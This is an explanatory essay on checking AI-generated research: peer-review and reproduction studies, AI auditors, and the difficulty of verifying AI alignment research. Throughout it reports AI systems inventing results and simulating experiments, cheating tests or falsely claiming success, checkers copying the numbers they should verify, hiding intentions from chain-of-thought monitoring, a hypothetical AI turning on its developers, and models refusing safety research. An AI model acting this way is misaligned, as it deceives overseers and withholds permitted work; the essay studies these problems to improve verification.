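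Reviewers rated the papers' presentation above their research. On a four-point scale, the average scores were 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution to the field. Reviewers criticised the experiments in almost every review, most often for covering too few datasets or situations. An AI reviewer rated the same papers more favourably, with an average of 5.00 on a different scale.

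Tang and colleagues also asked the reviewers to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw results. They recorded integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Of the reviews, 21 described fabricated results, 22 invented methods or comparisons, and 16 invented citations.

Tang and colleagues argue that ordinary peer review cannot expose such problems. That is plausible for a number with no source in the logs, but a careful reader could find some of the other problems without the code. For example, 37 reviews described contradictions within a paper, such as an abstract and a table that gave different numbers. The study also had no group that reviewed the papers without the artifacts, so it can't show how many of the problems such a group would have missed.

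The 28% could be too low, because even reviewers with access to everything can overlook a problem. One paper received scores of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its three reviews raised an integrity concern about the artifacts. Reviewers reported violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a score of 0 and in 2% of those that gave a 6. Highly rated papers may still have had more violations than reviewers reported, because a reviewer who finds invented results will naturally give a low score, and one who doesn't look very hard may give a 6.

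The study comes from the system's developer, and two of its authors are also among the named reviewers. Reviewers had some help from a language model on three quarters of the reviews, mostly to polish or summarise text. Still, the scores are unfavourable, and a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to publish them.

### Experts who had studied the same question

Kirgis and colleagues chose reviewers who knew far more about the question than a normal reviewer would. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave an AI agent each paper's central question. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't have found their answers online. The original authors, who had already spent months on the problem, then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

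One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

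Their criticisms show what an informed reader can judge from a write-up:

- **Importance.** The reviewer of the personas paper couldn't see why the agent's way of representing personality traits mattered, because it worked no better than an existing one. The other reviewer thought that the agent had contributed little beyond earlier work.
- **Design.** The agent had apparently hand-picked the five main traits it studied, and one of its measures might have been circular.
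- **Conclusions.** In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap".

Nguyen could see without the logs that failure with a few signals can't rule out all the others, but he would have needed the logs to find out whether the agent had really run those tests.

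Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had dropped their more attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. An auditor who looked only for dishonesty would have passed both papers, even though the research was weak. The logs did help explain why, showing that in the personas project the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

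The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The study included only two papers, although an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

The agents also had AI reviewers. One saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it could have recognised a good one. A more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too much on that verdict.

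The AI reviewers' comments were more useful than their verdicts, because the comments included many of the objections that human experts later made. For example, one comment was that failure with six hand-designed statistics didn't prove the agent's general conclusion. But the serious objections were mixed with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats to their claims instead of designing the better experiments they needed.

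## Reproducing the results of AI-generated research

*Reproduction* means running a study's original code on its original data to see whether the reported result comes out. *Replication* means testing the same claim again with new data or a new implementation. A checker can choose among several such checks, which differ in the work they require and the faults they reveal.

### Five checks on one result

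Suppose an AI agent claims that its program can recognise pneumonia from the sound of a cough. The agent had 1,000 recordings, five from each of 200 patients, half of whom had pneumonia. It set aside 200 recordings as test data. Its paper reports 96% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The claim is false, and a checker discovers this in stages.

1. **Matching the paper to the logs.** The log of the final run also gives 96%. This check would have exposed a number that appeared only in the paper, but the AI invented the 96% and wrote it into the log as well.
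2. **Rerunning the code.** The same code on the same data gives 90%, which exposes the invented number.
3. **Reanalysing the data another way.** The checker writes her own script to score the program's saved answers and gets 82%. Because of a coding error, the AI's script had dropped the 40 recordings that the program was least sure about. It counted 144 right answers out of 160, when the full count was 164 out of 200. The rerun had repeated this error.
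4. **Reimplementing the method from its description.** A colleague builds the program again from the paper, without looking at the code. According to the paper, no patient had coughs in both the training data and the test data, so he divides the recordings by patient. Going by the majority verdict on each patient's five coughs, his program is right about 24 of 40 test patients, or 60%. The AI's code had divided the recordings at random, so its program had learned to recognise individual patients. This is data leakage.
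5. **Replicating with new data.** A program that guessed would be right about at least 24 of 40 patients 13% of the time, so the 60% could be luck. The colleague tries his program on 1,000 patients at another hospital, and it is right about 505 of them. The 60% was a chance finding.

The later checks usually take more work, and their failures are harder to interpret. A reimplementation can fail because the original was wrong, because the paper left out a necessary detail, or because the colleague made a mistake. A test at the second hospital may fail because the hospital uses different microphones.

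A result can pass all five checks and still support a wrong conclusion. Suppose the program had been right about 80% of patients in both hospitals. If both hospitals recorded pneumonia patients on noisy wards and healthy people in a quiet office, the program might have learned to recognise ward noise. The 80% figure would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the program can detect pneumonia from a cough. In a better replication, researchers would record everyone in the same room.

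Outsiders often lack the material for the easiest checks. In a survey of AI research systems, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that 83% release code but only 38% release seeds and execution traces. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Without it, a rerun may give a slightly different result, and the checker has to judge whether the difference is due only to chance.

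### Failures in practice

An early independent test of The AI Scientist found several of these kinds of faults. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, had the system look for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. It ran on GPT-4o and tried 12 ideas, ten of them its own. Five experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

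One of the papers was about *cross-validation*, in which a researcher divides the data into parts and uses each part in turn as test data. The idea was to save energy by adjusting the number of parts. The system's code was supposed to try two, three, four and five parts, but it used two every time, and the system never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared to perform better than the standard one, although by design it could only save energy. Rerunning the code would have given the same misleading result, but someone who understood the method could have rejected that result without running anything. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns more generally that generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm.

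Other systems have reported experiments that never took place. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning projects. In eight of them, it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. In one case the researchers traced, the code had failed to run and the agent had simulated the results. The agent kept doing this even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication.

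The count of eight comes from an AI judge that could read the code and logs. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, noticed fewer cases. One reviewer pointed out that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5.

Invented results are harder to notice when they aren't the main ones. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers that included secondary experiments the system had never run, again despite explicit instructions. A checker who compares only the main result with the logs would miss these.

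These systems used models that are now old, but later studies have also found problems. *MLReplicate* (2026) tested six research systems and found invented content and inconsistent methods in all areas of their work. Liu and colleagues cite SciIntegrity-Bench, a 2026 test that put AI systems in situations designed to encourage research misconduct. Of 231 runs, 34.2% failed or produced flawed work. That figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary research. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results when they audited their newer agents.

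### What a successful rerun shows

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often reproducible results come from code that doesn't match the report. They started with 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system that tries to improve existing AI models. They could audit only 96, mostly because the rest were missing data or trained models. AI models looked for possible faults in the code, and three of the researchers checked the models' findings.

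The auditors reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of the 96 projects. Many attempts failed for practical reasons, so a failure often wasn't evidence that the claim was false. In one project, a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. The auditors could run only the last stage of the experiment and got a score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24.

In 28 of the 96 projects, the researchers found at least one fault in how the code matched the report. Ten projects used a method substantially different from the one described, and seven leaked test data or answers. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers for 8 of the 28 faulty projects and 25 of the 68 sound ones. A successful rerun was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely for a sound project as for a faulty one, so a successful rerun should raise confidence that the code matches the report from 71% to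 76%.

A rerun is much better evidence that the AI didn't invent the number, though it can't rule that out either. One project's code had results written into it that it should have calculated. A program like that can print the same numbers on every run without doing the experiment.

A reproducible number can still support a wrong conclusion. In another project, the report said one technique had cut an error score from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. Even if the score was correct, a reader who trusted the report would have adopted the wrong technique.

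Human researchers' code can mislead a checker in the same way, as it did at first when Chandna and colleagues reran the preference-training experiment.

### AI agents that do the checking

Reproducing a paper used to take too much human work for most conferences to attempt it routinely, but AI agents are reducing that work. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X conference. Agents spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 tables and figures. Later repeat audits of ten of the papers took a median of 40 minutes per paper.

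The agents produced fresh results for 48 of the 133 items. Most of the 85 failures required no action from the authors, who had often declared in advance that an experiment needed private data or a very long run. People reviewed the agents' complaints and sent the authors 20 of them, which concerned ten papers. The authors revised code, supplied missing material or explained what the agent had misunderstood. Reviewers eventually closed all 20 complaints, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

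An AI checker is not independent if it copies the answer it is supposed to check. Dong and colleagues cite SocSci-Repro-Bench, in which agents sometimes returned the numbers from the paper they were checking when missing material made reproduction impossible. An agent's statement that it reproduced a result is therefore only another justification, but the conference also kept a record of the commands and output from every attempt.

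An agent can also repair too much. If it keeps changing a program until it produces the reported number, it has tested its own program rather than the original. Shen and colleagues allowed their auditing agent to correct file paths and similar details but not to change the method.

In the conference audit, authors could also influence the checker through checklists in which they stated what their code could reproduce and what might prevent reproduction. When the agents audited ten papers again, they requested action in 58% of their assessments with the completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. Some of these requests were probably unnecessary, because the authors knew things that the agents couldn't see. But if an AI wrote the paper, it might also fill in the checklist, and could then excuse a fault that the auditor would otherwise have reported.

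AI checkers also raise false alarms. Shen and colleagues' agent, ReAgent, flagged 23 of the 28 projects with faulty code and 16 of the 68 sound ones, according to counts calculated from its published scores. ReAgent was thus about 3.5 times as likely to flag a faulty project as a sound one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same model and material, flagged 19 of the 28 faulty projects and 47 of the 68 sound ones. It flagged both groups at about the same rate, so its flags provided almost no evidence of a fault.

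People need to check an agent's objections before acting on them. In a 2026 project to reproduce papers from the machine-learning conference ICML, the organisers withdrew a claim that one paper was wrong because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### Audits with known faults

Auditors are easier to evaluate when someone knows in advance which items are faulty. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports three studies of this kind, covering scientific results, data and code. All three were preregistered, so the hypotheses and the rules for judging them were fixed before the auditing began. The main auditor was a version of GPT-5.6, and it examined programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company.

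For the study of results, Dong made a correct and a faulty version of each of 74 short reports. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, results file and log disagreed. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three, as in the pneumonia example. A simple program that matched every number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent fabrications.

The table compares the AI auditor with simple programs. The auditor read each result and data table four times and each piece of code eight times. An item counted as flagged if the auditor found a serious fault in any reading. The likelihood ratios compare faulty items with sound ones.

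| What was checked | Checker | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently fabricated results | Matching program | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 | no flags |
| Consistently fabricated results | AI auditor | 23 of 25 (92%) | 12 of 74 (16%) | 5.7 |
| Data tables | Rule-based program | 92 of 140 (66%) | 0 of 140 | no false alarms |
| Data tables | AI auditor | 65 of 140 (46%) | 4 of 140 (3%) | 16 |
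| Code, with the whole problem as the task | AI auditor | 88% | 69% | 1.3 |
| Code, with one step as the task | AI auditor | 73% | 36% | 2.0 |

The auditor usually caught fabricated results by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two small probability distributions should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. However, two of its 23 successful flags were based on wrong calculations. Running the code caught 70 of the 74 faulty reports. In the other four, the correct values were so close to zero that the comparison treated the errors as rounding.

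Eight of the auditor's 12 flags on supposedly correct reports pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. For example, some reports stated that a program had read its inputs from a file when it hadn't. A false alarm rate can therefore partly measure mistakes in the test. Dong found these mistakes only by reading every flag on the supposedly correct reports.

In the study of data, the two checkers caught different faults and together flagged 112 of the 140 faulty tables. The rule-based program checked for problems such as duplicated rows and impossible values. The AI auditor caught some errors that required understanding the columns. For example, in one table the radii of a material's three kinds of atom had a range of 135 picometres but an average of only 1.6. A range of 135 means the largest radius is at least 135, so the average of the three must be at least 45. Dong had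 converted the average to a different unit. But the auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which some of the values to be predicted had been shuffled between rows.

The auditor did worst on scientific code, where it saw no tests. Each program was meant to solve one step of a larger research problem, and numeric tests written by scientists determined which programs were correct. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor sometimes flagged a correct step for not solving all of it. Naming the step as the task roughly halved the false alarms, but the auditor also caught fewer faults.

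Repeated reading had a similar drawback. With the step as the task, a single reading flagged 62% of defective programs and 20% of correct ones, a ratio of about 3.1. Eight readings caught more faults, but the ratio fell to 2.0. Claude Haiku 4.5, auditing its own code, detected far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 did. It may have had the same blind spots as when it wrote the code, or it may just be a weaker auditor.

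Dong worked alone, used small items and relied on AI models for every judgement that the tests couldn't settle. Some of the scientists' tests may reject correct programs. The studies are better evidence of which faults each check can detect than of how often it would succeed on a full research project.

### Expert checks and new experiments

Experts can also recheck an AI's statements without using its code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this for the research system of the same name, made by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research question, and it works for up to 12 hours. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, too much for anyone to check in full.

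The company had experts assess 102 statements from three reports. They couldn't see the code or sources behind a statement, so they had to do their own analysis or search the literature. They confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall:

- 85.5% of those based on data analysis
- 82.1% of those based on published literature
- 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted such findings

The last figure is the least certain, because the percentages imply there were only 19 such statements. But it suggests that Kosmos was much better at calculating results than at interpreting them. If a conclusion depended on one statement of each type and their errors were independent, all three statements would be right only about 41% of the time. The company chose the three reports itself and considered them representative.

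One Kosmos run shows the difference between confirming an analysis and replicating a finding. Researchers had activated certain brain cells in mice, which lowered the animals' body temperature and protected their brains from injury. They gave Kosmos unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of 17 mice. Like the researchers, Kosmos concluded that the cold brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, its estimates almost exactly matched theirs.

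This is good evidence that Kosmos analysed the data correctly. It doesn't show that other mice would respond the same way, because both analyses used the same animals. The data also couldn't show how the nucleotides had increased. Kosmos argued that the brains were recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones, but the measurements captured only a single moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would take measurements over time.

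A laboratory experiment can test an AI's hypothesis with material the AI has never seen. Mitchener and colleagues mention the Virtual Lab, an AI system that designed new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that neutralise the COVID-19 virus. How much such a success shows about the AI depends on how many of its other designs failed and whether the AI or the scientists chose which to test.

Suppose an AI proposes 200 drugs for a disease and scientists choose 40 to test on cells. Even if none works, at least one could easily succeed by chance, as with the 20 tests of the memory supplement. The scientists can retest the successful drugs on fresh cells, because a useless drug is unlikely to succeed by chance twice. To learn whether the AI's advice helped, they would also need to test drugs chosen without it, because the 40 may have done well due to the scientists' own knowledge in choosing them.

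Reanalyzing the same data cannot fully test some of Kosmos's findings. For example, Kosmos found statistical evidence that high levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. Another expert can confirm the statistics, but to find out whether the protein itself reduces scarring, researchers have to raise its level in some animals or patients and compare them with untreated ones.

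## Claims that cannot yet be tested

Researchers could test Kosmos's suggestion about SOD2 by raising levels of the protein in animals. For other claims, nobody can run an experiment or look up a record before someone has to act. For example, an AI may forecast the sea level in 2080, argue that free will is an illusion, advise a company to change its strategy, or write a report assuring a developer that its next AI system will behave well.

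### Why no test is available

Some claims are untestable in principle. If an AI argues that a doctor should never lie to a dying patient, no observation could settle the question. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats a task as unverifiable when the correct answer depends on who judges it. A task with many correct answers, such as "name a prime number above 100", can still be verifiable, because anyone can check a given answer.

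Other claims are too expensive or too dangerous to test. If an AI advises a baker to open a second shop instead of starting a delivery service, and she can afford only one, she will never learn how the other would have gone. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works but may kill the patient, while an experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a body.

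People can test a forecast eventually, but often too late to use the result. A town deciding now whether to build a sea wall can't wait until 2080 to check a sea-level forecast.

An assurance about a future AI system is hard to test because the system may not exist yet and the direct test is dangerous. The test would be to give the system a chance to do serious damage and see whether it does. The developer instead has to infer from safe situations how the system will act in dangerous ones, and may not survive a wrong inference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

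### AIs that do safety research

*Alignment* research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers whether AIs could do this research as well as the best human experts, and how people could tell if they did. He thinks human researchers may be too few and too slow if AI speeds up AI development.

He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, a measurement either improves or doesn't. In "normal science", experts judge whether an experiment was sound and what it means, and later experiments can correct them. In *conceptual research*, people have no experiments or formal proofs to rely on, so they can only think and argue about the work. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

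Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He worries more about the conceptual part, such as overall strategies and the reasoning that combines many results into a judgment about safety. Philosophers and futurists have long argued without reaching much agreement.

An evaluator can also look at the process that produced the work. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A scientist often has good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but may have no such reason with an AI.

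*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, 2026) focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, whereas deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

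### Testing a nearby consequence

Someone who can't test a claim may be able to test something that follows from it. For example, an AI system that is safe to trust with safety research shouldn't sabotage such research in a trial. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to work on safety research.

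This method assumes that the consequence would probably fail if the main claim were false. A system that would sabotage research only when the stakes were high enough could pass the trial. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which a similar assumption failed. Researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought. The training hid the intentions, but the model still exploited flaws in its tasks. A developer who expected a cheating model to write about cheating would have wrongly cleared it.

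People can also test whether a model's answers are consistent. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) ask a model for related probabilities in separate conversations. If it gives a 20% chance that a city will flood by 2050 and a 30% chance that the city will flood by 2050 because a dam breaks, at least one answer is wrong. But a model can pass this test by giving every disaster a probability of zero, so inconsistency is much stronger evidence against a model's reasoning than consistency is for it.

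### Relying on the AI's track record

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best guide for a novice. For an AI, the inference runs from its accuracy on claims that people have checked to its accuracy on claims they haven't. It is valid only if

P(right | the claim will be checked) = P(right | the claim will not be checked)

The AI's reliability must not depend on whether anyone will check the claim. This condition would fail, for example, if an AI were always right about routine facts but right only half the time about matters of judgement, and people mostly checked routine facts.

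| | Routine facts | Matters of judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 checked claims | 90, all right | 10, of which 5 right | 95% |
| 100 unchecked claims | 20, all right | 80, of which 40 right | 60% |

Someone who relied on the 95% figure would expect five mistakes among the unchecked claims, but there are 40. The AI behaves the same way whether or not anyone checks it, but the record is misleading because the checked claims are easier. Keeping a separate record for each kind of claim would expose the problem, though here the record for matters of judgement would include only ten claims.

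Difficulty can also change how an AI behaves. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. An evaluator would not predict these rates from a good record on solvable tasks.

Separate records don't help if an AI can recognise which claims people will check and behaves differently on the others. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer describes an AI that plans to do six-month projects safely and then turn against its developers when they ask it to create its successor. Every completed project would improve its record. Clymer thinks developers might detect such a plan in the AI's thoughts. A commenter on his *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) argues that, to stop an AI from telling original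 research apart from work people can grade, developers would have to withhold so much knowledge that the AI might be of little use.

A company that can't afford to check all of an AI's claims can have the AI commit to its answers and then check ten at random. If only 60% of the answers were right, all ten would pass 0.6% of the time. But this works only for claims that someone could check now if they paid to, so it can't test an answer to a question about 2080.

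Evidence from human forecasters is discouraging too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, forecast risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve with their estimates of risks by 2100, and finds no significant correlation. Knowing who had been accurate therefore gave little help in choosing between the long-range estimates. The accurate forecasters may still be right about 2100, but nobody can know yet.

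The individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that always predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Its good record is no reason to trust it about an unprecedented catastrophe, which it would never predict.

### Asking several systems

A verifier could ask several differently trained AIs the same question. This assumes that each does better than guessing and that they don't all make the same mistakes, but models from different companies share many errors. Asking one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that repeated answers can confidently reproduce a shared error, and recommends using a model's confidence to decide what to verify.

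*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AIs could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. The test used 92 pairs in which the researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The 19 models, from eight developers, were right between 41% and 60% of the time, and only the best was narrowly above chance. Because the models were mostly guessing, a vote among them would not be reliable either.

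The "right" answer in this test was one researcher's opinion, so a model could have disagreed for good reasons. But the models also shared a bias, giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they had been instructed to ignore this.

Several studies by AIs can share a mistake even if each study is sound given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find a new AI system safe but rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose each paper would wrongly clear a dangerous system 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would clear it about six times in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make all ten papers clear any system. They would then all clear a dangerous system at least 10% of the time. Ten favourable papers would therefore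 be at most 10 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one, compared with at most about 170,000 times if the errors were independent.

### Giving experts more time

Experts could instead work through the AI's argument slowly. This assumes that careful thought brings them closer to the truth and not just to agreement.

In the study by Baig and colleagues, discussion didn't even reliably bring researchers closer to each other. Ten safety researchers scored proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Their preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, which is about chance. Only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion matched clearly more often, at 68%. However, the researchers had only an hour to discuss 15 proposals.

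The forecasting tournament ran for four months and had participants exchange reasons and try to persuade each other, but they still badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Averaging forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did, and the group's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of a typical individual.

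### Optimists and pessimists

Carlsmith hopes to automate the experimental part of alignment research first and use it to improve how people evaluate the conceptual part. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people notice them. If an AI trained on easy problems also does well on medium ones, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to grade.

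Clymer is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks graders don't need to know the right answer if they can recognise good habits of inquiry, such as changing one's mind when the evidence changes. Developers could train AIs on questions that graders have no strong opinions about, then check whether the AIs can rediscover findings withheld from their training. He asks only that the AIs reach better conclusions than people would without them.

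Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance of success if developers hand over the work to AIs that are trustworthy and capable enough at the start, even with only about a month's lead over rivals. The estimate excludes AIs that secretly work against their developers or behave differently in tests. A track record is most misleading in those cases, so the estimate is of little use for judging the overall risk.

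Bowkis and colleagues also set aside AIs that deliberately sabotage research, but they are still pessimistic. If people reward AIs for research that looks right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Some may be mistakes that no human would make. For example, an AI might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Practising on easier tasks doesn't solve this, because nobody can measure how well the skill carries over to tasks they can't grade.

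Science often recovers from bad judgement. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to give it up. That mistake didn't endanger anyone, but if developers release a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment, they may not get a chance to correct it.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that any overall verdict on safety is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence. But he is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think that people and AIs could go badly wrong even in combining the evidence. Their objection seems strongest where the verdict rests on many studies with shared assumptions, and weaker where one decisive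 experiment would be enough.

### What arguments can do that tests cannot

An argument can show that people have been asking the wrong question. Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for humans alone to build a safe superintelligence. He came to think this was a mistake, because humans could first build safe AIs that match top researchers and then work with them. Anyone who could build a safe superintelligence alone could also build these less capable AIs, so this route is available whenever the direct one is. Readers can check that reasoning themselves, whereas an experiment would only have answered the original question.

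Arguments can also show how far a result extends. Suppose someone claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The first 40 tests, from n = 0 to n = 39, all support the claim. But n² + n equals n × (n + 1), so at n = 40 the formula gives 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41 and not prime. Someone who could run only those 40 tests would learn more from this algebra than from the test results. In its research agenda, UK AISI likewise calls for both a theoretical argument for why an alignment method works and data that support the theory. Good results on today's systems are more reassuring with a sound explanation of why they should hold for more capable ones.

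People may be able to judge an argument fairly consistently even when they can't verify its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues collected 1,461 objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and had experts rate their quality. When more than one expert rated the same objection, the experts agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on an index based mainly on these ratings. The researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. But one researcher rated nearly all the objections, and at least half of them had no other rater, so the score partly measures agreement with that person's taste.

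Finally, someone who understands the reasons for a piece of advice can tell when it stops applying. If the AI recommended a second bakery because a new railway station will bring commuters past the door, the baker can look up whether the city has approved the station. If the city later cancels it, she knows to drop the plan. She would not know this from the recommendation alone, even if the AI had a perfect record.
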